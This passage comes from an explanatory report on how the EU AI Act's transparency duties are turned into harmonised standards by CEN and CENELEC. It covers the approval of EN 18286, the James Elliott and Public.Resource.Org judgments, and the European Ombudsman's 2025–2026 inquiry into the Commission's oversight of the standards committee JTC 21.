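# Who decides what transparency means under European AI standards

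## How a legal duty becomes a technical standard

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a few practices and sets requirements for AI systems with a high potential for harm, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

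Several provisions of the EU AI Act concern transparency, which here means information that a company or public body owes to a specified recipient: a supervisory authority, a business customer, a person talking to a chatbot, or the public. Explainability is narrower. It is the ability to give reasons for a system's output that a person can understand, and a company may publish a great deal about a model without having that ability.

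The transparency provisions are short and rely on phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" and "good understanding", without specifying how much detail is enough. For high-risk systems, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked two private standards organisations to supply the missing detail. For general-purpose models, it points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025.

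### The duties and their recipients

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank that uses purchased software to score loan applicants. A downstream provider builds its own AI system on another company's model.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Recipient | What they owe |
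|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Instructions for use, and a system whose output deployers can interpret |
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, generative tools and some other systems | People who meet the AI or its output | Notice of the AI, machine-readable marks on synthetic content, disclosure of deep fakes and emotion recognition |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation |
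| Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models | Downstream providers | Information on the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models | The public | A summary of the training content |
| Article 86 | Deployers of high-risk systems | A person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role in that decision |

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official consolidated text, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give downstream providers enough information to understand the model and meet their own obligations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and is the only item that has to be public. Providers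 of free and open-source models need not prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream providers, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Any provider may protect trade secrets in what it gives to downstream companies.

Article 53 requires companies to document the facts listed in Annexes XI and XII about a model and how they made it, including the computing power and energy used to train it. It does not require that the model be explainable, so a company can document all of this even if its own engineers cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer.

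Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output, which allows for systems that cannot help explain it at all. According to TechRound, a British business news site, Article 86 lets individuals ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal effects for them. The deployer will often know only what the provider put in the instructions, so in practice the quality of that explanation depends on Article 13.

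Article 50 covers more everyday encounters with AI. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (official wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Companies that offer generative tools must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. According to the European Commission's guidance, the marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but engineers can disagree about what each of those terms requires.

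### Essential requirements and technical detail

The EU has used the "New Approach" to regulating products since 1985. Legislators limit a law to essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve, and leave the technical means to European standards. A harmonised standard is one written for this purpose at the Commission's request. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 governs the relationship between the Commission and the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The work for the AI Act has gone to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies.

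The guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated July 2025) uses Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, to illustrate the division between law and standard. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". A standard could specify to whom it must be acceptable, who makes the judgement, how to estimate the remaining risk, and whether to consult the people affected. In older fields the answer may be a number, such as the parts per million of lead that a food may contain, which food scientists can check by testing a sample in a laboratory. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg doubt that AI experts will manage anything similar, because AI products are too diverse and experience with them is too short. They expect standards that prescribe procedures and rely on expert judgement.

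No laboratory test establishes whether a hospital has received enough information to interpret a diagnostic tool's output. The drafters of a standard on Article 13's transparency requirements therefore have to decide which facts a provider must write down, in what form, and how much training to assume the reader has. These are choices about who bears the burden when information is missing, and they seem no more technical than the wording of the law.

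Companies may ignore harmonised standards and work directly from the legal text. The standards bodies usually try to build on international standards from ISO and IEC, and write their own where those do not match the legal requirements. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing standard on AI management systems, does not fit the law.

### From request to citation

So far, EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard for the AI Act that has passed through the whole procedure. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is the set of documented procedures an organisation uses to keep its work in line with requirements. Although EN 18286 is not a transparency standard, its passage shows where each actor can intervene, and a future standard on Article 13 has to take the same route.

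The Commission begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision that names the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. Under Article 40 of the Act, it must first consult stakeholders and the AI Board, where the member states sit. Representatives of the national governments must approve the request. The standards organisations may turn it down, though Pouget and colleagues note that they usually accept even when they doubt the deadline. The Commission issued its first request for the AI Act in May 2023, while the law was still a proposal, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, that the Commission updated the request in June 2025 to match the final law and extended the deadline to August 2025,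 and that they missed the new deadline too.

The request covers ten areas for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management and, for Article 13, "transparency and information provisions". Article 40 also provides for requests on general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not issued any, so none covered Article 53. The Commission therefore makes the first decision in the procedure, which is whether there will be a standard at all.

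JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies send experts to its working groups, and national committees, often called mirror committees, decide each country's comments and votes. The experts receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC, and confidentiality rules bar them from revealing discussions or working drafts. A draft goes forward when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. Organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can join the discussions but cannot vote. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

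The Commission follows the drafting at this stage but does not write the text. It described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU body that investigates complaints of maladministration. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers without voting rights, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the existing drafts. The Commission maintained that it may not interfere with the technical content, provided that the drafters follow the proper procedure and the content matches the law. That proviso matters because an official who tells a working group that a clause falls short of the Act is giving legal advice, and everyone present knows that the Commission will later decide whether the standard gets any legal effect.

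The complete draft then goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments and send them to the working group. Countries often want opposite changes. The experts may look for a compromise or reject a comment, but a country whose comment is rejected may later vote against the text. Very negative comments can force a rewrite and a second enquiry. Pouget and colleagues describe another option, which is to delete the disputed material. The standard may then pass easily because it no longer covers everything the Commission requested.

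EN 18286 entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Commission's standardisation page. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has annexes comparing it with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and with ISO/IEC 42001. Another annex, labelled ZA, relates it to the requirements of the AI Act.

Then the national standards bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text. Only they can reject it, and a rejection can send the draft back for more work and another vote. Comments submitted with a yes vote should propose only minor edits. According to the project record of ISS, the Serbian standards body, this stage for EN 18286 falls between 14 May and 11 June 2026.

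CEN and CENELEC publish an approved standard, and the national bodies adopt it in their own catalogues. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the first deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July, and EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists its national version as valid from 3 August. Companies could now buy and follow the standard, but doing so gave them no legal advantage yet.

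That advantage depends on the Commission's review, in which officials check whether the standard meets the terms of the request and offers the level of protection that the law requires. In other sectors the Commission has hired outside consultants for such assessments, but for the AI Act it relies on the AI Office, with help from its own Joint Research Centre. If the officials are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard by adopting a decision that publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Without this citation, a standard has no special status in law. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert records as applicable from 14 October 2026. The Parliament's briefing also places the publication in October. The review took about three months, while more than three years passed between the first request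 and the finished text.

Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state may lodge a formal objection if it believes that the standard does not fully satisfy the essential requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, keep it with restrictions, or withdraw it, so the institution that approved the standard also rules on the complaint.

### What the presumption does

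Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Ordinarily a provider has to show that its system meets the law. If it follows a cited standard, authorities and courts presume that it complies, and an authority that wants to act must prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's guidance on the AI standards. The authority can still win, but it would have to show that the system falls short of the Act even though the provider did what the standard prescribes, which is much harder than pointing to a gap in a company's own reasoning.

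Article 40(1), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reproduces in its amended form, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses onto the articles of the law, so that providers can see which duties it covers. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption for its quality management system, but not for the instructions it owes deployers under Article 13. It must defend those instructions without a presumption until the Commission cites a standard that covers them. When drafters delete material at the enquiry stage, each provider has to decide for itself how to meet the duties that material would have covered, and the authorities may later disagree.

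Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 13, and to the duties on general-purpose models, which include Article 53. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore omits the one duty that the only cited standard is meant to cover. The legislators seem to have assumed otherwise, because a subparagraph they added to Article 40(2) in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3. Authorities will probably treat the presumption as covering both, though a provider whose case depended on the point would have reason to worry.

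Article 40(1) does not cover Articles 50 and 86. For marking and labelling AI-generated content, the Act instead provides for codes of practice, and the Commission may lay down common rules if it finds a code inadequate. The Act has no comparable mechanism for individual explanations, so their content will depend on deployers, the authorities and ultimately the courts. Of the transparency duties in the table, only those in Articles 13 and 53 can therefore be covered by a standard that brings a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has requested such a standard only for Article 13. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the Code of Practice under Article 53(4), but doing so does not bring that presumption.

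Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or rules with equivalent status, for all of the Act's requirements in Section 2. Without a transparency standard or equivalent rules, the manufacturer would therefore need an outside assessor.

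### Common specifications

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications itself, and these bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It may do so only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that departs from the request or does too little for fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable cited standard, and none expected within a reasonable time.

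For high-risk systems, at least one of these conditions has been met since the standards bodies missed their deadlines. For general-purpose models, the Commission cannot use the power yet because it has not made the request that must come first. Pouget and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the Commission had given no public sign of intending to use Article 41. A year later, the legislators cited the "delayed availability" of common specifications, among other instruments, to justify changing the Act's timetable. The EU therefore responded to the late standards by moving the dates, and left the drafting with CEN and CENELEC.

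### The calendar after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The Parliament and the member states' governments signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Recital 40 attributes the postponement to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
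|---|---|---|
| Article 53, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 50, notices and marking | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Article 13, high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

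The documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied for more than a year without a standard or a request for one. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches.

Article 86, the right to an explanation, applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 because it is outside the chapter that the legislators postponed. But a person can invoke it only against a high-risk system, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The right therefore appears to have little effect before then.

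Many systems will be exempt from Article 13 for longer. A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Systems for private deployers have no such deadline, so a bank or employer that buys an unchanged older system in 2029 may never be entitled to the information that Article 13 describes.

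## What judgments and an official inquiry say about control

EN 18286, which private experts negotiated in confidential meetings, has had effects in EU law since the Commission cited it in October 2026. If its requirements for AI providers are too weak, it is not obvious who is accountable, because CEN and CENELEC wrote it and the Commission approved it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled on the relationship between the Commission and the standards bodies in two cases, one about gravel and the other about toys and nickel-plated goods. The European Ombudsman has since examined how the Commission supervises the AI standards.

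### James Elliott Construction

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from a supplier, Irish Asphalt. Cracks then spread through the floors and ceilings until nobody could use the building. The company made repairs costing more than €1.5 million and sued the supplier, arguing that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when it meets air and moisture. The contract required stone that met the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard that CEN had written for the EU's directive on construction products. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to read EN 13242 and whether the EU's judges had any authority to interpret a document written by a private association.

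The EU Court of Justice ruled in October 2016 (case C-613/14) that it could interpret EN 13242, a harmonised standard written by CEN, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court's power to answer questions from national courts covers acts of the EU institutions, and CEN is not one. But the Court had already accepted jurisdiction over measures that other bodies adopt to implement EU law, and it counted harmonised standards among these. CEN had to work within essential requirements set by a directive, the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the drafting, and the standard gained its legal effects only when the Commission published the reference. A manufacturer that followed EN 13242 enjoyed a presumption that its product was fit for use, so a judge had to consult the standard to know whether the presumption applied.

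This gives the Court a say over the AI standards too. If courts in two countries interpret a clause in a cited transparency standard differently, either can refer the question to the Court, which will decide what the clause means.

The Court also limited the effect of standards in private disputes. Because the presumption existed to let products circulate freely between member states, it did not bind an Irish judge deciding under Irish sales law whether the stone was fit for its purpose. By the same reasoning, a bank could probably sue the supplier of its credit-scoring software over useless instructions even if the supplier had fully complied with a cited standard.

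Paragraph 45 of the judgment, on the Commission's part in the process, has become important in the argument over AI. In September 2025, Teresa Anjinho, the current European Ombudsman, derived two duties from it in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry. The Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts comply before it publishes their references. Neither duty includes a measure of how closely officials must look.

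### Public.Resource.Org

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were toy standards covering chemistry sets, other chemical toys, and nitrosamines, a group of substances that can cause cancer and can occur in rubber. The fourth described how to simulate wear on coated objects before testing how much nickel they release. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, including its copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024 (case C-588/21 P).

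The EU's regulation on access to documents lets an institution withhold a document to protect someone's commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest here because cited standards form part of EU law, and under the rule of law people must be able to read the law free of charge. That includes companies that need to know their obligations and people the law protects, who may want to check whether a product complies. If the Commission cites a standard on Article 13, a trade union could use it to find out what information an employer should have received with its hiring software.

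The Court did not rule on copyright, as CEN and CENELEC stressed in a joint statement (Euronews, 2024), but the applicants' law firms predicted that the outcome would require "a full reset" of European standardisation.

The judges also considered only finished and cited standards. Anjinho pointed this out in April 2026 in a second letter to the Commission, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Readers can see from the finished standard which facts a provider has to write down, but they would need the minutes to find out which facts the drafters considered and dropped, and who wanted them dropped.

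### Free access since 2024

Free access has so far been limited. According to *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, CEN and CENELEC had 24,982 European standards in early 2026, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN, the German national body, offered 446 of the harmonised standards free of charge, or about one in eight. The shortfall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because KAN counts every standard written at the Commission's request, while the judgment covers only those that the Commission has cited. Marion Winkenbach, who manages DIN's publishing arm, sees no financial damage yet, partly because the standards bodies interpret the ruling narrowly. DIN takes "access" to mean that people can read the text online.

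The international standards organisations ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 over its handling of access requests. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they complain that the Commission failed to consult them, failed to assess whether the overriding public interest extends to international standards as distinct from harmonised ones, and ignored possible harm to international relations. The case matters for AI because CEN and CENELEC build on ISO and IEC texts wherever these fit the law. If the two organisations win, parts of a future AI standard could be harder to obtain than the rest.

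A ruling of 21 April 2026 (C-155/24) went further in favour of readers. It followed an earlier dispute, C-160/20, over the ISO methods that EU tobacco law prescribes for measuring cigarette emissions. According to a summary by IBF Solutions, a product compliance firm, access to such standards must be general, effective, free and non-discriminatory, and the EU must bear the cost because its own legislators made the standards obligatory. Clarke-Williams (2026) reports in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, written for the legal news service MLex, that this holds even where intellectual property rights protect the text. CEN and CENELEC (2026) nevertheless welcomed the judgment as confirmation of the current approach and noted that the Court had once again not ruled on copyright.

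The part of the tobacco ruling about costs may not apply to AI, because the tobacco methods are compulsory and the AI standards are not. The older judgment, Public.Resource.Org, does apply, since the toy standards it concerned were also voluntary. The Commission reads that judgment as requiring it to disclose a harmonised standard once the reference is in the Official Journal, so anyone should have been able to request the text of EN 18286 since October 2026.

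The journal article *Is it really all about the money?* explains that standards bodies hold the copyright in harmonised standards and depend on sales to fund their work. The Commission later cited these commercial interests as a reason to keep the drafting papers closed too.

### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that investigates corporate lobbying, was finishing a report on the AI standards in December 2024 when it asked the European Commission how a process without public minutes or a public list of participants could be under democratic control. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025), dated 8 January, the Commission said that both documents existed and that the experts could read them on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, but that data protection and copyright prevented their publication. It added that it was not responsible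 for how the standards bodies worked or for "the content they produce", and that it could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them.

The Observatory also asked about a JTC 21 plenary meeting held in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that the national standards body hosting a meeting chooses the venue, and that the next plenary had been at the university in Bath.

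On 12 May 2025 the Observatory sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned, which argues that the EU's rule-of-law principles apply to standard-setting. The same day it requested the affiliations of the JTC 21 experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. It complained to the Ombudsman in July. On 28 August DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

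Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility "seems to be difficult to reconcile with recent case law". She put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21 members' names and affiliations. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen signed the Commission's reply of 12 February 2026.

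| What the Observatory asked for | What the Commission answered |
|---|---|
| Publication of the experts' affiliations | The platform shows only which national body appointed an expert |
| Public declarations of interest by consultants, including the clients they represent | Rules modelled on those for expert groups would shut out AI providers |
| Publication of minutes and working documents | These are not part of EU law, and disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially |
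| A better balance of interests | The work needs industry's expertise, and funding and reporting duties already support other groups |

The Commission supported its last answer by citing an internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, however, it had acknowledged that industry had a majority.

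### What CEN and CENELEC keep confidential

CEN and CENELEC make their own confidentiality rules and summarised them in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their internal regulations state that working documents should stay within the participating organisations. Every meeting begins with a code of conduct that forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. Experts also assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, though they may still use their own material if this does not harm the exploitation of the joint text. A consultant could therefore publish her own proposal on instructions for use, within limits, but a colleague who disagreed with it would struggle to tell the public whose it was.

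JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group. The European Trade Union Confederation coordinates a newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers and ten editions at the time of the reply. CEN and CENELEC say this is more than they usually do. Anyone may comment at the public enquiry, but a complete draft already exists by then.

The Commission also suggests that interested people register with their national body and ask to take part, which would let them see the minutes. But they would have to keep the minutes confidential, so this route is of little use to a journalist or researcher who wants to write about them.

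Five AI Office officials can log in to the JTC 21 folders, where the secretariat uploads minutes after each meeting. In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it had access to the list of all registered members, more than 200 people. It later told the Ombudsman that DG CONNECT had held no documents about the committee's membership or ongoing work when the Observatory asked for them. Both statements can be accurate, because the EU's access rules apply to documents that an institution holds, and reading a file on someone else's platform may not count as holding it. If so, the public's right to see a document depends on whether an official has saved a copy.

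The Commission reasons that a standard has no legal effect before it is cited, so drafts, minutes and expert contributions are not part of EU law. It concludes that the Public.Resource.Org judgment creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them. Without such an interest, the Commission argues, it must refuse access because disclosure would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

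The first part of this argument is a sound reading of the judgment, but it doesn't prove as much as the Commission needs. The Court never considered drafting papers, so it left room for other reasons to release them, such as the Observatory's argument that they bear on fundamental rights. The claim of commercial harm is also stronger for drafts than for lists of names. People might use a nearly finished draft instead of buying the standard, but it is hard to see how CEN and CENELEC would lose sales if readers knew which company employed each expert.

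### The Commission's account of its own role

The reply of February 2026 is quite different from the answer of January 2025. The Commission now "fully recognises" its responsibility for detailed monitoring and describes a central role for itself before, during and after the drafting.

Most of this is the familiar procedure of request, review and formal objection. For the drafting stage, the Commission also points to the standards bodies' annual reports and, for the AI Act, an additional report every six months, which must describe how CEN and CENELEC have included small firms and societal groups. The Commission's observers in JTC 21 look for defects that would later prevent citation.

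The Commission also listed steps it had taken since James Elliott. It had revised the template for requests, written guidance for officials on when they may publish a reference, and moved the references from the Official Journal's series for communications to its series for legislation. The list includes a handbook on standardisation, the *Vademecum*, although the edition the reply cites dates from 2015, a year before the judgment.

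The Commission still maintains that, as long as the procedure is followed and the standards fit the law, it "is not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance".

Other powers of the Commission are hard to reconcile with this limit. Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012) requires the Commission to set the content requirements that a requested standard must meet. Article 41 of the AI Act goes further by allowing the Commission to adopt common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory, and it mentioned guidance as a way to fill gaps in the meantime. Its restraint on content therefore applies to the texts that CEN and CENELEC are drafting, and it could still regulate the same subject through common specifications.

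### The argument over conflicts of interest

The Observatory wanted the standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission objected that these experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 applied that rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs.

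An outright ban on experts with conflicts of interest would exclude most engineers who know how a hiring tool or a medical classifier works in practice, because they work for companies that sell them. But most of the Observatory's demands were for disclosure, which excludes nobody, since a consultant could name her clients and go on drafting.

In its analogy, the Commission also leaves out part of its own rules. Its 2016 decision on expert groups applies the conflict-of-interest test only to people appointed in a personal capacity to act independently. Organisations, including companies, may sit in the same groups openly as representatives of their interests. Similar rules for JTC 21 could treat AI providers the same way. The Commission did not rule out disclosure, but wrote that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

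### The decision of November 2026

In April 2026 Anjinho thanked the Commission for its cooperation and for documents that included material obtained from the standards bodies. But she thought the reply left important issues unresolved, above all what legal instruments the Commission had to make the drafting more transparent. She asked for a meeting between her team and Commission officials before 16 June.

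The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her reasons, according to the decision summary *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), were that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation.

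Anjinho nevertheless stressed that procedures for designing measures as important as harmonised standards should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. The European Ombudsman published the announcement two days later as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

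The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC would not have to act on the Commission's encouragement. In April Anjinho asked whether the Commission could require more transparency, but by November she was asking it to encourage more, which may mean she found no clear power to compel. The Commission has some leverage because it writes the terms of each request. A future request could ask for published minutes, just as the current one asks for reports every six months, although CEN and CENELEC could decline it.

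The Parliament and the national governments could also create the duty that the Ombudsman could only recommend. They could do so through the new regulation on European standardisation that the Commission has proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026) reports on the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that welcomed it.

### Whether legal fit can be separated from content

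Anjinho's decision relies partly on a review of content by an institution that says it has no power over that content. The two positions are compatible if reviewing a text means accepting or refusing it, and interfering means rewriting it. Whether that distinction matters in practice depends on the subject of the standard.

EU chemicals law limits nickel release from objects that stay in contact with the skin to 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week, and coated objects must stay below that limit for at least two years of normal use. The standard that Public.Resource.Org requested describes how to simulate those two years in a laboratory. Engineers choose the abrasive and the duration, and a poor choice would weaken the law. But because the law already sets the limit, an official can ask whether the test measures compliance with it.

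Article 13 of the AI Act contains no such number. It requires instructions that are relevant and comprehensible to deployers, and lists what they should contain. The list includes, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people.

Suppose a tool that screens job applicants judges 90 per cent of them correctly. It is right about 94 per cent of applicants under fifty, who make up four fifths of the total, but only 74 per cent of older applicants. Under one draft standard, the provider must report accuracy on a representative sample, so the employer sees the 90 per cent figure. Under another, the provider must report accuracy by age group, so the employer learns that the tool is wrong about roughly one older applicant in four. Both drafts are clear, and a laboratory could reproduce either result.

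To judge whether the first draft satisfies Article 13, an official must decide whether an employer needs the breakdown to use the tool appropriately. The drafters will have argued over the same question. If the official refuses the draft, she in effect chooses something close to the second one. If she accepts it, every provider that reports the single figure gains the presumption of conformity.

The same difficulty affects the Commission's criteria for the final review, which come from a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for outside consultants. Under these criteria, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. No clause on when a breakdown is appropriate can fully satisfy both criteria, because merely repeating "when appropriate" leaves the choice to each provider, while specifying when it is appropriate interprets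 the law.

Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product, not a company's competence or resources, but whether instructions are comprehensible depends partly on who reads them. The Commission cited EN 18286 even though it sets requirements for how a provider organises its work, so officials presumably do not apply this criterion literally.

When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission has already ruled on one such choice. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 largely because that standard treats risk as a risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. This was a finding about legal fit, as the Commission presented it, but it also settled what a provider's quality management must address. Officials who reviewed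 the drafts in February 2025 objected, among other things, to the level of detail in the technical requirements, which determines most of the content of a standard on information.

Part of the distinction survives. Officials can let the experts decide whether a provider presents its figures in a table or a data file, and which statistical method it uses. More than one level of detail may also be adequate. In practice, the Commission can therefore veto a transparency standard that falls below some minimum, and its observers can warn the drafters in advance. CEN and CENELEC still write the first draft and choose among acceptable versions. When the Commission is more than a year behind schedule and providers are waiting for legal certainty, it is harder to refuse a mediocre text, which gives the drafters more influence.

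The judgments and the inquiry establish who may request, approve, refuse and interpret a standard, but they cannot establish who wrote a given clause. Neither James Elliott nor Public.Resource.Org depended on who had sat on the CEN committees, and Anjinho examined the Commission's conduct, not the experts'. Even the platform that Commission officials use lists an expert from a large AI company under the national body that appointed him, without naming his employer.

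## Counts and surveys of who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the employers of the experts on JTC 21, so outsiders have had to work them out. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, searched the internet for members and concluded that companies and consultancies held more than half of the seats. A year later the Commission, relying on a questionnaire that the committee had sent to its members, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. Both claims can be right, because the majority depends on how one classifies a few consultants.

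### Seats and votes

People usually join JTC 21 by applying to a national standards body. Danish Standards says that everyone can take part through its mirror committee. The Belgian body, NBN, charges a membership fee. The European Trade Union Confederation's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reports that Belgian environmental, social and consumer organisations wrote to the minister for economic affairs to ask that NBN lift this barrier. Small groups may also struggle to find out whom to approach. In a survey for the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the fourteen member states that answered had no office or contact person for small firms, societal groups and academics interested in national standardisation.

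According to a European Commission report on national participation, each mirror committee has to find a consensus among national stakeholders, which the national body then presents in Europe as the country's single position. In JTC 21's working groups, however, the experts that national bodies send speak for themselves or their employers.

The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC hold the votes. Their delegations decide strategy at JTC 21's plenary meetings, and the members vote on complete drafts at the public enquiry and the formal vote. A draft passes only if enough members support it and those members represent enough of the population.

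A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them if it pays the fees. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described this to Corporate Europe Observatory as a "business-oriented model". A large company may therefore have a voice in several national votes.

Organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment take part by a different route. They are known as Annex III organisations, after an annex to Regulation 1025/2012 that is unrelated to the AI Act's own Annex III. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of training slides, lists their rights. They may join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, with the same rights as the other experts. They may comment at the enquiry and the formal vote, and they may submit a favourable or unfavourable opinion,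 which all voters can see while the ballot is open but which does not count in the result. In its own part of the slides, the union confederation calls this right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and says it rarely uses the right. To affect a vote, it has to persuade national bodies, and it does not have an expert in each of the 34.

### The Observatory's count

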